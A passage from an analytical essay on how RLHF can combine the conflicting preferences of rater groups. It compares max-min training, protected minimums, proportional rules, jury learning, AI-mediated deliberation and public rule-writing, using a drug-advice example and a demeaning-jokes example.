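| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Both methods scored well below max-min training with perfect knowledge of both groups' preferences, which reached 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics. Sharing traits helped most when the minority was very small. On the mathematics task, sharing traits did worse than plain max-min training once the minority reached 15%, presumably because the group then had enough ratings of its own.

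Mukherjee and colleagues designed their tasks so that the groups had something in common. Raters in case A probably share some preferences too, such as for clear and accurate answers, and a shared-trait model could learn these from all of them. But they disagree about whether the model should give the advice at all, and the majority's ratings contain little information about how strongly a 1% minority wants it.

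### The zero point decides the conflict

Max-min training compares the levels of different groups' scores, but comparisons between answers reveal only the differences between scores within each group. In the worked example, the minority's reward model scores the contested answer 2.2 points above its rival, and the majority's scores it 2.2 points below. Without the KL penalty, how often the trained model gives the contested answer depends entirely on which answer the developer scores as zero.

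| What scores zero for both groups | Minority's average | Majority's average | Max-min choice of q |
|---|---|---|---|
| The midpoint between the two answers | 1.1 × (2q − 1) | 1.1 × (1 − 2q) | 50% |
| The refusal or inoffensive joke | 2.2 × q | −2.2 × q | 0% |
| The contested answer | −2.2 × (1 − q) | 2.2 × (1 − q) | 100% |

In the first row, any move away from an even split pushes one group below zero, so the model does best by giving each answer half the time. In the second row, the majority is always the worse-off group, and its average is highest if the contested answer never appears. In the third row, the minority is always worse off, so the contested answer appears every time. All three sets of scores fit the ratings equally well. Group size doesn't affect the results, which would be the same for a minority of 1% as for one of 20%. With a KL weight of 1 and an even start, the contested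 answer's share in the three rows becomes 50%, 10% and 90%. These results are less extreme but depend just as much on the zero point.

A developer could use bargaining theory to set the zero point from which each group's gains are measured. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) defines the egalitarian rule as maximising the smallest gain over each party's "disagreement value", which is what that party gets if negotiations fail. For a chatbot, the natural equivalent is what each group got from the model before this round of training. But when two groups want opposite answers, every change makes one of them worse off than before, so the rule leaves the model unchanged, and one that gave frank advice 10% of the time before training will still do so afterwards.

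Another option is to rescale every group's scores to run from 0 for its least favourite answer to 1 for its favourite. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) uses this kind of normalisation because nobody can observe whether one person's reward scale is really larger than another's. With two answers, it gives an even split again. With more, the result depends on which other answers are in the pool. Suppose the developer adds a botched draft of the frank advice, which the majority places as far below the frank advice as the frank advice is below the refusal. The majority's scores are now 1 for the refusal, 0.5 for the frank advice and 0 for the draft, while the minority still gives the frank advice 1 and the refusal 0. Max-min training now gives the frank advice two-thirds of the time, since at that rate both groups have an average score of two-thirds. The model never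 gives the draft, but including it makes the majority's dislike of the frank advice look milder.

Alamdari and colleagues prefer to compare ranks. For each person, they calculate the fraction of all possible models that the person would like less than the chosen one, and they choose the model that makes the lowest of these fractions as high as possible. In a simulation with five people who each cared about a different warehouse, this produced a Gini index of 0.02, where 0 means perfect equality, while the egalitarian rule applied to raw rewards produced 0.29. Ranks remove the arbitrary scale, but they also don't show when one group has much more at stake. In the two-answer example, they lead to an even split however much either group cares.

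Even the gaps between scores are doubtful measures of what a group stands to lose, because comparisons don't measure how much an answer matters to a rater. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) finds that Bradley–Terry scores poorly predict how large an improvement raters report when asked directly. A rating scale with a fixed reference point, such as "this answer leaves me no better or worse off than no answer", would give zero some meaning, although groups may still use the scale differently.

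### A guaranteed minimum for a named group

Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, study a method that serves the main population while guaranteeing a protected group a minimum. Training solves

maximise average r₁ − β × KL, subject to average r₂ ≥ J

where r₁ is the main population's reward, r₂ is the protected group's reward and J is the minimum. In the solution, each answer's new probability is proportional to

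old probability × e^((r₁ + λ × r₂) / β)

The multiplier λ is a penalty weight, as in Safe RLHF, but here it rises while the protected group is below its minimum. If the group is already above the minimum, λ is zero and training follows the main population alone.

In this example, the majority is the main population, the minority is the protected group, the KL weight is 0.5, and the contested answer starts at 50%. Without a minimum, the contested answer would appear about 1% of the time. Raising that to 30% requires a λ of about 0.81. The combined score gap is then −2.2 + 0.81 × 2.2, or about −0.42. Dividing by 0.5 gives log-odds of about −0.85, which is a probability of 30%.

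But J is a level of reward, so it has the same zero-point problem as the max-min objective. Latham and Moharrami state that an absolute welfare threshold requires a specified reward origin. In this example, if the refusal scores zero, a minimum of 0.66 requires the model to give the contested answer 30% of the time. If the scores are centred, it requires the contested answer 80% of the time. If the contested answer scores zero, no model can reach 0.66, because the group's highest possible average is 0. Latham and Moharrami also mention requiring a set improvement over the starting model instead. Adding a constant to the scores doesn't affect this improvement, but the guarantee then depends on the starting model's behaviour. A developer could more transparently set the minimum as a frequency, such as 30%, and calculate the reward level from that.

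The method also requires the developer to name the protected group. In case B, naming the raters who enjoy demeaning jokes would require the model to tell such jokes 30% of the time. The developer could instead protect the people whom the jokes demean. Suppose a model serves only the raters who enjoy these jokes and would tell them 99% of the time without a constraint, while the targets have exactly opposite preferences. A minimum of 95% inoffensive jokes then requires a λ of about 1.67. The formula is the same in both versions, so the developer needs some other basis for deciding whom to protect.

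Latham and Moharrami say that protecting a group in this way needs ratings from an identified group and a justified threshold, but their experiment has neither. It makes safety the main goal and treats helpfulness as the protected interest, with a minimum that closes 70% of the available gap in estimated helpfulness. Training cut the average shortfall from 0.24 to 0.0006 and raised the estimated safety score, which shows that the optimisation can work with real preference data. As in Safe RLHF, the guarantee covers only averages. The method extends to several protected groups only if one model can satisfy all the minimums at once, and no model could satisfy both of the minimums just described for case B.

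### Influence in proportion to numbers

A max-min rule can give a 1% minority as much influence as everyone else combined. Proportional methods tie influence to group size instead. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from random dictatorship, which picks a rater at random and gives that rater's favourite answer. If each choice in the worked example reflects a rater's settled view, this rule produces the contested answer 26% of the time.

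We can't always tell from comparisons how many raters favour each answer, because different populations can produce identical comparisons. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which shares are possible. The share of raters who favour an answer can't exceed the share who choose it in its worst head-to-head contest. If the pool contains frank advice, a refusal and three botched drafts that everybody ranks below the frank advice, at most 26% of raters can favour the frank advice, at most 74% the refusal and none the drafts. Since the shares must add up to 100%, they can only be 26%, 74% and 0%. Adding bad drafts therefore doesn't change the result, although it did under the Borda count and the stretched 0-to-1 scores.

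They also propose a limit on how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. In the strictest version, the group can't get its favourite answer chosen more often than its share of the population. Looser versions allow more, but only a group that makes up the whole population can get its favourite every time. A developer can also gradually adjust the method to favour the answer that beats every other in majority votes, but this gives up some proportionality.

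Alamdari and colleagues describe another proportional rule, the proportional veto core, under which any x% of people can block x% of the options. If every frequency of the contested answer from 0% to 100% is an option, a minority of 20% can block the fifth of the range it likes least, which is everything below 20%. The majority can block everything above 20%, so the contested answer appears 20% of the time. Proportional rules limit how often a harmful preference prevails, but they still let some demeaning jokes through, as does any model that mirrors the raters' split.

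A milder way to help neglected groups is to give them more weight without ignoring everyone else. In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) keep a running average of each group's past scores and give lower-scoring groups more weight. A group that trails another by 0.1 on their 0-to-1 scale gets about 2.7 times its weight. They trained models to match the survey answers of different countries and US demographic groups. On one task with US groups, serving only the worst-off group (the max-min rule) gave an average score of 0.434 and a lowest group score of 0.294. Adaptive weights raised the average to 0.499 and reduced the lowest score only slightly, to 0.285. In many of their other tests, adaptive weights improved both figures, though on one task a small model had a better average with the max-min rule.

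These scores measure how closely a model matches a group's survey answers, so 1 means a perfect match for every group and the zero point isn't arbitrary. Developers who train on comparisons have no such scale. Matching a group's survey opinions is also a different task from deciding whether to act on them.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, provide a guarantee that covers many overlapping groups at once, so one person can count both as a parent and as a drug user. A group's distortion is the average benefit its members would get from the best fixed mix of answers for that group, divided by the average benefit they actually get. In the worked example, a person picks an answer worth 1 to them over an answer worth 0 in 90% of comparisons. With enough data, the method then keeps every group's distortion to about 1.37 or less,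 so each group gets at least about 73% of the benefit its best mix would give. A group's distortion can approach 1 if nearly all its members share a favourite answer that training allows.

In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 under this method and 1.28 under Nash learning, which gives everybody the mix of answers that no other mix beats in head-to-head votes. The guarantee assumes that everyone's benefits lie between 0 and 1, which supplies the zero point that comparisons lack. The method also gives different groups different answers, so it is closer to separate group models than to one model that gives everyone the same answers. It needs more data as the smallest group shrinks. Because it measures only benefits to users, it would guarantee the joke-lovers in case B nearly the best jokes by their own standard, without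 counting the harm to the people the jokes target.

### Avoiding answers that divide people

A developer can also protect dissatisfied raters without knowing which group they belong to. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, generate several answers to a question and choose among them with a formula that penalises disagreement:

value = −(1/b) × ln(average of e^(−b × rating))

As b grows, the value becomes more sensitive to low ratings and approaches the lowest rating anyone gave. The method is therefore intermediate between averaging and max-min, applied to individual raters instead of groups.

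Suppose that in case A the minority rates the frank advice 9 out of 10 and the majority rates it 6, for an average of 6.6. Everyone rates a general summary of the drug's effects 6.4. With b set to 1, the frank advice has a value of 6.2 and the summary stays at 6.4, so the method chooses the summary. A stricter version first finds all the answers whose value is close to the best, then picks the least controversial. Both versions tend to disfavour contested answers, whether the dispute is about safer-use advice or demeaning jokes.

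The penalty can still protect a minority. If 80% of raters give a joke 8 out of 10 and the 20% it insults give it 2, the average is 6.8, but the value after the penalty is 3.6. A bland joke that everyone rates 5 would score higher. The penalty protects the insulted people only if they are among the raters, and in case A it leaves drug users with less useful information.

In tests with human raters on general questions, the strict version raised the average rating on the most divisive fifth of prompts from 7.62 to 8.34 and reduced the spread of ratings from 1.00 to 0.65. Since raters also liked the less divisive answers better overall, much of the disagreement was probably about quality. Zou and colleagues didn't build these tests around disputes over harm, where avoiding controversy may mean denying a group what it needs.

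When several human ratings aren't available, one method estimates disagreement by rewording an answer and measuring how much a reward model's score changes. This estimate had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human disagreement. But Zhang and colleagues found that a reward model can score answers almost as far apart when raters strongly disagree as when they agree. If a reward model gave every version of a demeaning joke the same score, the estimate would be low even if raters disagreed about the joke.

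### A veto for harmful tastes

The main objection to max-min training is that a group with harmful tastes can limit how well the model serves everyone else. With centred scores, the raters in case B who like demeaning jokes get them half the time, even if they make up 1% of all raters. If the contested answer scores zero, they can block inoffensive jokes completely. They have this influence only if the developer identifies them as a group, so anyone who can recruit enough like-minded raters to form a cluster has a reason to do so.

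Groups that object to harmless content can gain the same power. If the refusal scores zero in case A, a tiny group that dislikes any mention of drugs can keep frank advice from everybody, because its score is negative whenever the model gives it. Max-min training therefore doesn't reliably favour minorities that want something over people who want to deny it to them.

Proportional limits reduce this power but don't remove the harm. A more direct reply is to exclude malicious preferences before working out who is worst off, so the group in case B loses its claim to demeaning jokes. John Rawls, the philosopher best known for defending a rule of this kind, applied it to income, wealth and positions of authority, not to satisfied preferences. He also held that nobody has a claim to the pleasure of seeing others have less liberty.

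The developer can also apply max-min training only to answers that meet a shared safety limit. This is easier than judging raters' motives, and it restricts the method to disagreements it is well suited to, such as those over length or level of detail.

A third reply is to count the people whom the jokes demean as a separate group. With centred scores this changes nothing, because the targets prefer the inoffensive joke, as the existing majority does. The split stays at 50%, however badly the targets are hurt. For this reply to work, the developer also has to score the inoffensive joke as zero for everybody. There is a good moral reason to do so, since an inoffensive joke harms nobody and people who miss a chance to demean others aren't owed compensation. The targets' score then falls below zero whenever the model tells a demeaning joke, so max-min training teaches the model to stop telling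 them.

The same approach can support frank advice in case A. If a refusal scores zero and the scores exclude the majority's disapproval of what other people read, the majority's score stays at zero whatever the model does, while the minority gains from every piece of advice. The basic max-min rule ranks every option equally, because the lowest score is always zero. The version that Alamdari and colleagues tested then maximises the second-lowest score, which means giving the advice every time.

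An egalitarian developer can therefore treat the two cases differently, but only after deciding which losses count and what baseline to measure them from. Sharing one model also creates a conflict between groups. If the frank advice harms fourteen-year-olds who use the same chatbot, they become the group below that baseline, and a developer following a strict max-min rule must withhold the advice from every adult as well, however many overdoses it would have prevented.

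## The case for letting a jury or a public deliberation decide

An egalitarian developer must choose whose losses count, and a developer who writes a safety floor must choose what counts as harm. A company may have good reasons for either choice, but the people who lose by it can still ask why the company got to make it. The procedural view is a response to that complaint. Groups that disagree about harm may never find an answer they all think is right, but they may accept a fair way of reaching one. On this view, the developer should say publicly who decides and how, and let people dispute both.

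In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) start from the stakeholders, meaning everyone the system will affect. A developer can rarely ask all of them, so it could draw a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let stakeholders elect representatives. Someone would have to speak for small children and animals, whom ordinary rater pools leave out.

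Conitzer and colleagues expect wider input to reveal problems that a narrow group would miss and to make people more willing to accept the resulting system.

### A jury of predicted raters

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, developed a method that lets a developer decide whose judgement a model should follow after the ratings are in. They tested it on the toxicity of social media comments. It has five steps:

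1. Collect ratings, and ask each rater about characteristics such as gender, race and politics.
2. Train a model to predict how each individual rater would score a comment that nobody has rated. The model uses the comment's text, the rater's groups and the rater's identity, so it can learn where somebody departs from their group.
3. Allot the seats on a jury, usually 12. A developer might give six to conservatives and six to liberals, or reserve some for Black women.
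4. Fill the seats with randomly chosen raters who fit the description, predict each one's score and average the scores.
5. Repeat step 4 until there are 100 juries, and take the median of their averages as the verdict.

The last step, called a median-of-means, keeps a few badly predicted jurors from having much effect on the verdict. The developer also learns how many of the 100 juries would have reached the opposite verdict.

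The software can find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse its verdict. Suppose a jury has six seats for each of two groups, with a predicted score of 1.4 for each juror in one group and 0.5 for each juror in the other, and a comment counts as toxic if the average is above 1. The average is 0.95, so the jury accepts the comment. If the developer moves one seat to the stricter group, the average rises to 1.025 and the jury rejects it. The developer should be cautious about relying on a verdict that depends on one seat.

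The ratings came from an existing dataset in which 17,280 raters scored 107,620 comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), with five raters for each comment. If any score of 1 or more counts as toxic, raters disagreed with one another 35.9% of the time. On new comments, the jury model's predictions of individual scores were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a conventional model that gives each comment a single score. For Black raters, the conventional model was off by 1.12 points and the jury model by 0.65. A version given raters' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81 overall, so most of the improvement came from modeling individual raters.

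An average error of 0.61 is still large when the line between toxic and acceptable is at 1, but errors partly cancel out within a jury. When Gordon and colleagues treated the ten people who had rated the same comment as a jury, the predicted average rating differed from the actual average by 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the conventional model.

### Who gets the seats

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities, nearly all on Discord, to read sample comments and then design a 12-person jury for an imaginary social network. They analysed 16 of the juries because two moderators had misunderstood one of the categories. The share of non-White people on these juries was 2.9 times their share among the dataset's raters, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times as high. The jury model predicted the chosen jurors' scores with an average error of 0.62, compared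 with 1.05 for the conventional model.

On average, the moderators' juries reversed 13.6% of the conventional model's decisions, mostly on comments that divided raters more than usual. This figure probably overstates the effect of changing who sits on the jury, because the jury model also predicts ordinary raters more accurately. Some decisions would presumably have changed even with the dataset's original mix of people.

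Thirteen of the 16 moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten prioritised groups that the sample comments targeted. Three considered whether a group was likely to recognise comments as toxic when other groups did. Choosing jurors for their expected verdict comes close to deciding the case in advance. The software makes this easy because a developer can see how each possible jury would vote before choosing one.

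The jury's composition can also change with the topic. In one of Gordon and colleagues' examples, six jurors are permanent and the other six seats go to women when a post carries the #MeToo hashtag, or to Black jurors when it carries the Black Lives Matter one. This can separate cases A and B, which a pooled reward model cannot distinguish. Suppose six seats go to ordinary raters, who pick the contested answer 26% of the time, and six go to the people who would bear the harm. In case A, those are drug users who pick the frank advice 90% of the time, so it gets 58% of the predicted votes and the jury allows it. In case B, they are the people whom the joke demeans. If they pick the joke 10% of the time, as the majority does, it gets 18% and the jury rejects it.

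The result depends on who counts as bearing the harm. If the developer gives the six seats in case A to parents who worry about fourteen-year-olds, and they pick the advice 10% of the time, the advice's share falls to 18%. If the developer gives the seats in case B to the joke's audience because they will read it, the joke wins with 58%. Developers can reserve seats only for characteristics that the dataset records. The dataset that Gordon and colleagues used records whether raters are parents, but they don't list drug use among its characteristics. Recording drug use would raise the same privacy problem as sorting users into groups for separate models.

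Gordon and colleagues admit that a developer who selects racist jurors, deliberately or by accident, will get a racist model. They describe jury learning as a form of procedural justice, which concerns the process and doesn't guarantee a fair outcome. As a remedy, they propose that an organisation publish the composition of its jury, along with a version of the software that lets anyone see how different juries would decide. People could then object to the selection, much as parties in a US court can bring a Batson challenge when the other side removes jurors on improper grounds.

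In court, a judge can uphold such a challenge, but Gordon and colleagues don't propose an equivalent. They also warn that platforms could use juries to avoid blame for their own decisions. In case B, publication would expose a jury packed with people who enjoy demeaning jokes, but a company whose customers enjoy them might not mind.

The choice of jurors seems to matter less when a dispute is mainly about facts. The Chinese shopping site Taobao let its users vote on disputes over transactions, and more than 155,500 jurors cast over 6.2 million votes in 20 months. About 80% of the jurors were buyers, yet Kwan, Yang and Zhang found in *Crowd-judging* that jurors' bias towards their own side changed no more than 2% of outcomes. Jurors in a dispute over a purchase can look for evidence of what happened, but evidence is less likely to settle whether a joke demeans somebody.

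Jury learning classifies comments, but Conitzer and colleagues describe ways to use a jury in RLHF. In one, several people rank the answers to each question, a voting rule merges their rankings, and the reward model learns from the result. In another, a model of individual raters, like the one in jury learning, predicts how a representative sample of stakeholders would score each answer, and a formula combines the scores.

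The choice of formula matters because raters can exaggerate. If two raters give an answer 6 out of 10 and a third honestly gives it 3, the average is 5. The third rater can pull the average down to 4 by giving it 0 instead. The median is 6 either way, so the third rater gains nothing by exaggerating. But the median would also stay at 6 if the third rater sincerely thought the answer deserved 0, for instance because it demeaned them.

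### Discussion before the vote

Jury learning borrows the panel and the selection process from the courts but leaves out the discussion. Its verdict is a prediction of what particular people would have said on their own. No juror can learn during the process that frank advice prevents overdoses, or hear from the person a joke is about. This weakens the case for calling it a fair hearing, because the people whose answers it predicts don't know about the case and can't change their minds.

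Fan and Zhang (2020) tested juries of real people on disputed social media content. They recruited 82 people to serve in groups of six. In one design the jurors voted independently, and in another they talked in a chatroom for at least four minutes before deciding and could change their votes as they talked. Participants considered the juries fairer and more legitimate, but no more effective, than a process in which the platform announces its decision. Participants also thought the jury that talked showed more care than the one that didn't, but they disagreed about whether a jury's decision should bind the platform or only advise it.

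People who have just served on a jury may think better of juries than people who are only subject to the verdicts. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) found in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* that social media users preferred expert panels to digital juries, partly because they feared that jurors would impose their own views. Pan and colleagues add that any process will face doubts about its legitimacy from people who disagree with the outcome. This is a serious problem for the procedural view, which relies on the losing side accepting a decision because of how it was made.

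*Digital Jurors* (2025) examines user juries on two large Chinese platforms, Douyin and Sina Weibo. The jurors vote blind on moderation cases, without discussing them. This is cheaper than deliberation, but it can't correct a misunderstanding that several jurors share.

In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (2018), Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues studied whether discussion changes people's judgements. They hired 316 online workers to label short texts and formed groups of three in which one member disagreed with the other two. The two tasks were deciding whether a product review was sarcastic and whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. The groups discussed each disputed text in two rounds under pseudonyms. Each member then privately chose a label or marked the dispute as irresolvable.

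In groups that kept all three members, everyone ended up with the original majority's view about half the time. The remaining cases include lone dissenters who persuaded the other two and groups that stayed divided. The reported test doesn't separate these outcomes, so it isn't clear how often dissenters persuaded the majority.

Groups had more trouble resolving disputes that workers attributed to personal taste. When every member of a group gave this reason, the odds of reaching agreement were about 12% of the odds when no member did, other things being equal. Workers gave their reasons after the discussion, so some may have blamed taste because the discussion had failed.

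Discussion made workers more accurate on the task about people and places, whereas telling them only that others disagreed had no detectable effect. In case A, a discussion could also correct a false belief about how the advice affects overdose rates. But raters who know the same facts can still disagree about whether a joke is contemptuous, or whether that matters.

In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) had new groups discuss comments whose toxicity had divided the original raters, and turned the results into guidelines. The guidelines reduced disagreement by 11.2% on the most disputed tenth of comments, compared with 22.2% on a neutral task, rating how similar two words are. Giving raters more context about every comment instead raised their disagreement over toxicity by 3.54%, presumably because some people who had been unsure became sure in opposite directions. Most disagreement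 about harm remained after the discussion, so a developer would still need a rule for handling it.

### A mediator that drafts common ground

Another approach keeps participants apart and uses an AI system to relay their views to one another. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) introduces such a system, the Habermas Machine. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

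Small groups, usually of five, considered a political question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately wrote a short opinion. A language model drafted many group statements from these opinions, and a personalised reward model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predictions using a voting rule that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, and used the result only to choose which statements to show the members. The members then ranked those statements themselves and privately criticised the winner. The system wrote revised statements in response, and the members voted again.

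The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They preferred the machine's statement to one by a human mediator 56% of the time, although the mediators were participants with some training, not professionals. In the main experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time.

The process also brought people's opinions somewhat closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. Mediation raised this score by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person switching to the larger side adds 40 points, so the average effect equals one such switch in every five groups. When participants only read and rated one another's opinions, the score didn't change.

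Tessler and colleagues also measured how much weight the statements gave to each side, by converting the texts into numbers and placing them on a line from "agree" to "disagree". Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. The first statements gave their views a weight of 29%. The revised statements gave them 36%, more than their share of the groups, and the minorities' criticisms seem to have caused the increase. However, outside judges saw no significant difference between the machine's statements and the human mediators' in whether they included the minority's view.

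Some people also changed their minds, more often towards the majority than away from it. The initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. In 60.3% of rounds, participants reported no change in their views. The groups voted only on how to describe their common ground, so nobody was outvoted on the policy. Most dissenters thus kept their opinions and endorsed a text that accommodated them.

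Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with a group of 200 people that matched the UK population on age, ethnicity and other characteristics. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, but opinions on Brexit didn't change. If mediation doesn't shift views tied to long-standing political identities, it probably won't settle some disputes over harm either.

We can learn little about case B from the experiments. The researchers vetted the questions to reduce the risk of offensive comments, and they acknowledge that harmful opinions could lead the system to write harmful statements. A group statement can also record disagreement, while a chatbot has to either tell the joke or not. In case A, a mediator might find a rule that both sides could accept, such as giving frank advice, with a warning, to adults who say they will take the drug anyway. It is harder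 to imagine a compromise in case B that the joke's targets would have reason to accept.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* explains that designers can give minorities more influence by changing the voting rule. It also warns that the reward model may predict preferences less accurately for people from under-represented groups or people who struggle to put their views into words, so the statements they would prefer most might never reach the vote.

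### Letting the public write the rules

A chatbot answers far more questions than any group could discuss, so deliberation has to deal mostly with general rules. Constitutional AI is a method for training on such rules. The developer writes a list of principles, a language model uses them to choose the better answer in each pair, and the reward model learns from those choices. Anthropic's researchers wrote the first list fairly informally. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited members of the American public to help write another.

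The project used Polis, one of the online systems described in *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues, 2024). Participants submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. The software groups people who vote alike and shows what each group thinks, which can reveal unexpected agreement between groups. The public constitution included statements with support across the groups and left out those that divided them.

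Requiring a rule to win majority support in every group is a good way to find shared rules, but it leaves the hardest disputes unresolved. In case A, the minority backs a rule that allows frank drug advice and everyone else backs a rule against it. Neither rule passes because each side rejects the other's. In case B, a rule against demeaning jokes also fails because the group that enjoys them votes it down.

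The model then behaves as the rest of its training taught it to. If that training includes the pooled ratings, the model will lean towards the refusal and the inoffensive joke. Leaving out both divisive rules therefore disadvantages the minority in case A, and protects the joke's targets in case B only because most raters happen to dislike the joke.

In 2025, OpenAI's collective alignment project asked people in several countries to judge model answers, then compared their judgements with the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. Where the two conflicted, the company considered changing the rules, and it adopted some changes and deferred or declined others. Contested views therefore reached the people who write the rules instead of being dropped at the voting stage, but the company still had the final say.

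Conitzer and colleagues suggest having raters judge how well each answer satisfies each principle on a fixed list. A separate model for each principle would learn to score answers from these judgments, and each principle's score would then count as a vote. In case A, raters who prefer the refusal would have to indicate whether it does better on protecting health or on some other principle, which a plain comparison doesn't record. If people can't agree, Conitzer and colleagues add, they could split up and use different AI systems. Like separate group models, however, these would do little for the people the jokes demean.

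Public exercises also need rules before they begin. Goldberg and colleagues say that online dialogues need moderators to remove hateful or toxic statements, because these discourage some people from taking part. The organisers therefore apply a standard of harm before the public has discussed one. They could reduce this problem by publishing what they removed and why, though in case B that might mean repeating the statements that drove people away.

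### Disputes about the procedure itself

A group that expects to lose before one jury can demand a different one, so the dispute shifts from the right answer to who sits on the jury. In case A, drug users, parents and doctors can all claim seats, and the verdict is fairly predictable once the seats are divided. Appointing a second panel to choose the jury doesn't solve the problem, because someone would have to choose that panel too.

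Defenders can reply that people may agree more readily on how to select a jury than on particular answers, especially if they settle the method before they know which disputes will arise. The moderators' widespread preference for diverse juries slightly supports this, but they worked separately and never had to agree on a jury. Gordon and colleagues also describe a hypothetical platform owner who invites community members to test different juries and choose one together. This is more legitimate than a company choosing alone, though it still leaves out people outside the community.

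Drawing jurors at random would avoid arguments over who gets a seat. A jury of 12 would have an average of 2.4 members from a 20% minority, so their view would usually lose. About 89% of juries would have nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population. If that group is the target of the jokes in case B, a random jury will usually decide without hearing from it.

Discussion creates a different risk, that dissenters give in without changing their minds. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, changed jurors' pseudonyms so that groups didn't realise they had deliberated together before. The juries were consistent partly because discussion strengthened the initial majority, so this consistency is weak evidence that a jury has weighed the minority's reasons.

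Schaekermann and colleagues found that groups whose members contributed equally were less likely to agree than groups in which some members wrote much more than others. When the equal groups did agree on the factual task, they were also less likely to be right. Equal participation doesn't guarantee a better decision, but when one person dominates a discussion, a developer shouldn't assume that the agreement reflects what the others think. The researchers also offered a bonus when every member of a group chose the correct answer, which gave dissenters a small financial reason to agree with the rest.

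Several features of these experiments can reduce the pressure. Schaekermann and colleagues hid members' final choices until everyone had decided, and let people declare a dispute irresolvable. In the Habermas Machine, participants never confront one another. However, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people then lose the chance to build relationships with those they disagree with. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen this human side of deliberation.

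A developer who trains a reward model on the results should keep each person's private judgements from before and after the discussion, along with their reasons. If a drug user stops asking for frank advice after learning that it was medically wrong, the later judgement is the better guide, but the earlier one is probably better if they stop after an hour of other people's disapproval.

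## Whether a group's ratings express a shared and stable preference

Private judgements and reasons are worth keeping only if they reflect a view the rater holds. Group reward models, protected minimums and reserved jury seats also require the members of a group to hold roughly the same view and keep holding it over time. The ratings in the worked example don't establish this, because quite different pools of raters can give the contested answer the same 26% of wins.

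| Pool | What the raters do | Contested answer's share |
|---|---|---|
| A sincere minority | 20% prefer the contested answer and pick it 90% of the time; the rest pick it 10% of the time | 26% |
| Careless raters | 40% click at random; the rest pick it 10% of the time | 26% |
| Confused raters | 20% think they should mark the more harmful answer, so they pick it 90% of the time; the rest pick it 10% of the time | 26% |
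| A coordinated attack | 20% pick it 90% of the time because an organiser told them to; the rest pick it 10% of the time | 26% |

The careless pool contains no minority, and the confused raters may fully agree with the majority. A developer should screen out careless raters, rewrite the instructions for confused ones and block attacks. Only the sincere minority has a claim to influence. If raters score answers on a scale instead of comparing them, two groups can also seem to disagree only because one avoids high numbers.

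### Careless and improvised answers

Showing raters some pairs twice exposes random clicking. Someone who clicks at random makes the same choice both times for 50% of repeated pairs, compared with 82% for someone who picks the contested answer 90% of the time.

Attentive raters can be inconsistent too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* draws on Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. They had no opinion but answered anyway, and researchers call such responses non-attitudes. Other people form a preference on the spot from the context, so they choose differently when the same outcome is described as "90% survival" or "10% mortality". A rater who picks the same answer in 75% of contexts may still have a weak preference worth using, unless the choice depends on the wording or on which answer came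 first.

This inconsistency affects the aggregate ratings. In the paper's experiments on two datasets, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's judgment on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. But if people from one group are less consistent, perhaps because they are rating in a second language, removing inconsistent raters also reduces that group's share of the pool.

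An early attempt at screening raters shows that carelessness is hard to distinguish from sincere belief. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected safety ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. One set contained 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from raters in India and the United States. For a second set, 123 Americans each rated all 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 of these 123 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Speed is reasonable evidence of inattention, but a rater who sincerely thinks a chatbot's words can't hurt anyone would also label every conversation safe, and this filter could remove them.

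Safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. A developer who removed raters for disagreeing with the experts would therefore remove mostly the more permissive ones. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledged that distinguishing sincere beliefs from noise needed more work, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) still calls it a practical challenge. It recommends publishing each rater's choices instead of only an average. Nobody can check whether disagreement is sincere without those individual choices.

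Some methods assume that minority ratings don't express a shared and stable preference. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), which concerns image generators, simulates minority ratings by reversing randomly chosen labels, then trains a model to detect and suppress them. Random reversals imitate careless clicking fairly well but are a poor stand-in for the ratings of people who consistently want frank drug advice, so success on them doesn't justify discounting those people's ratings.

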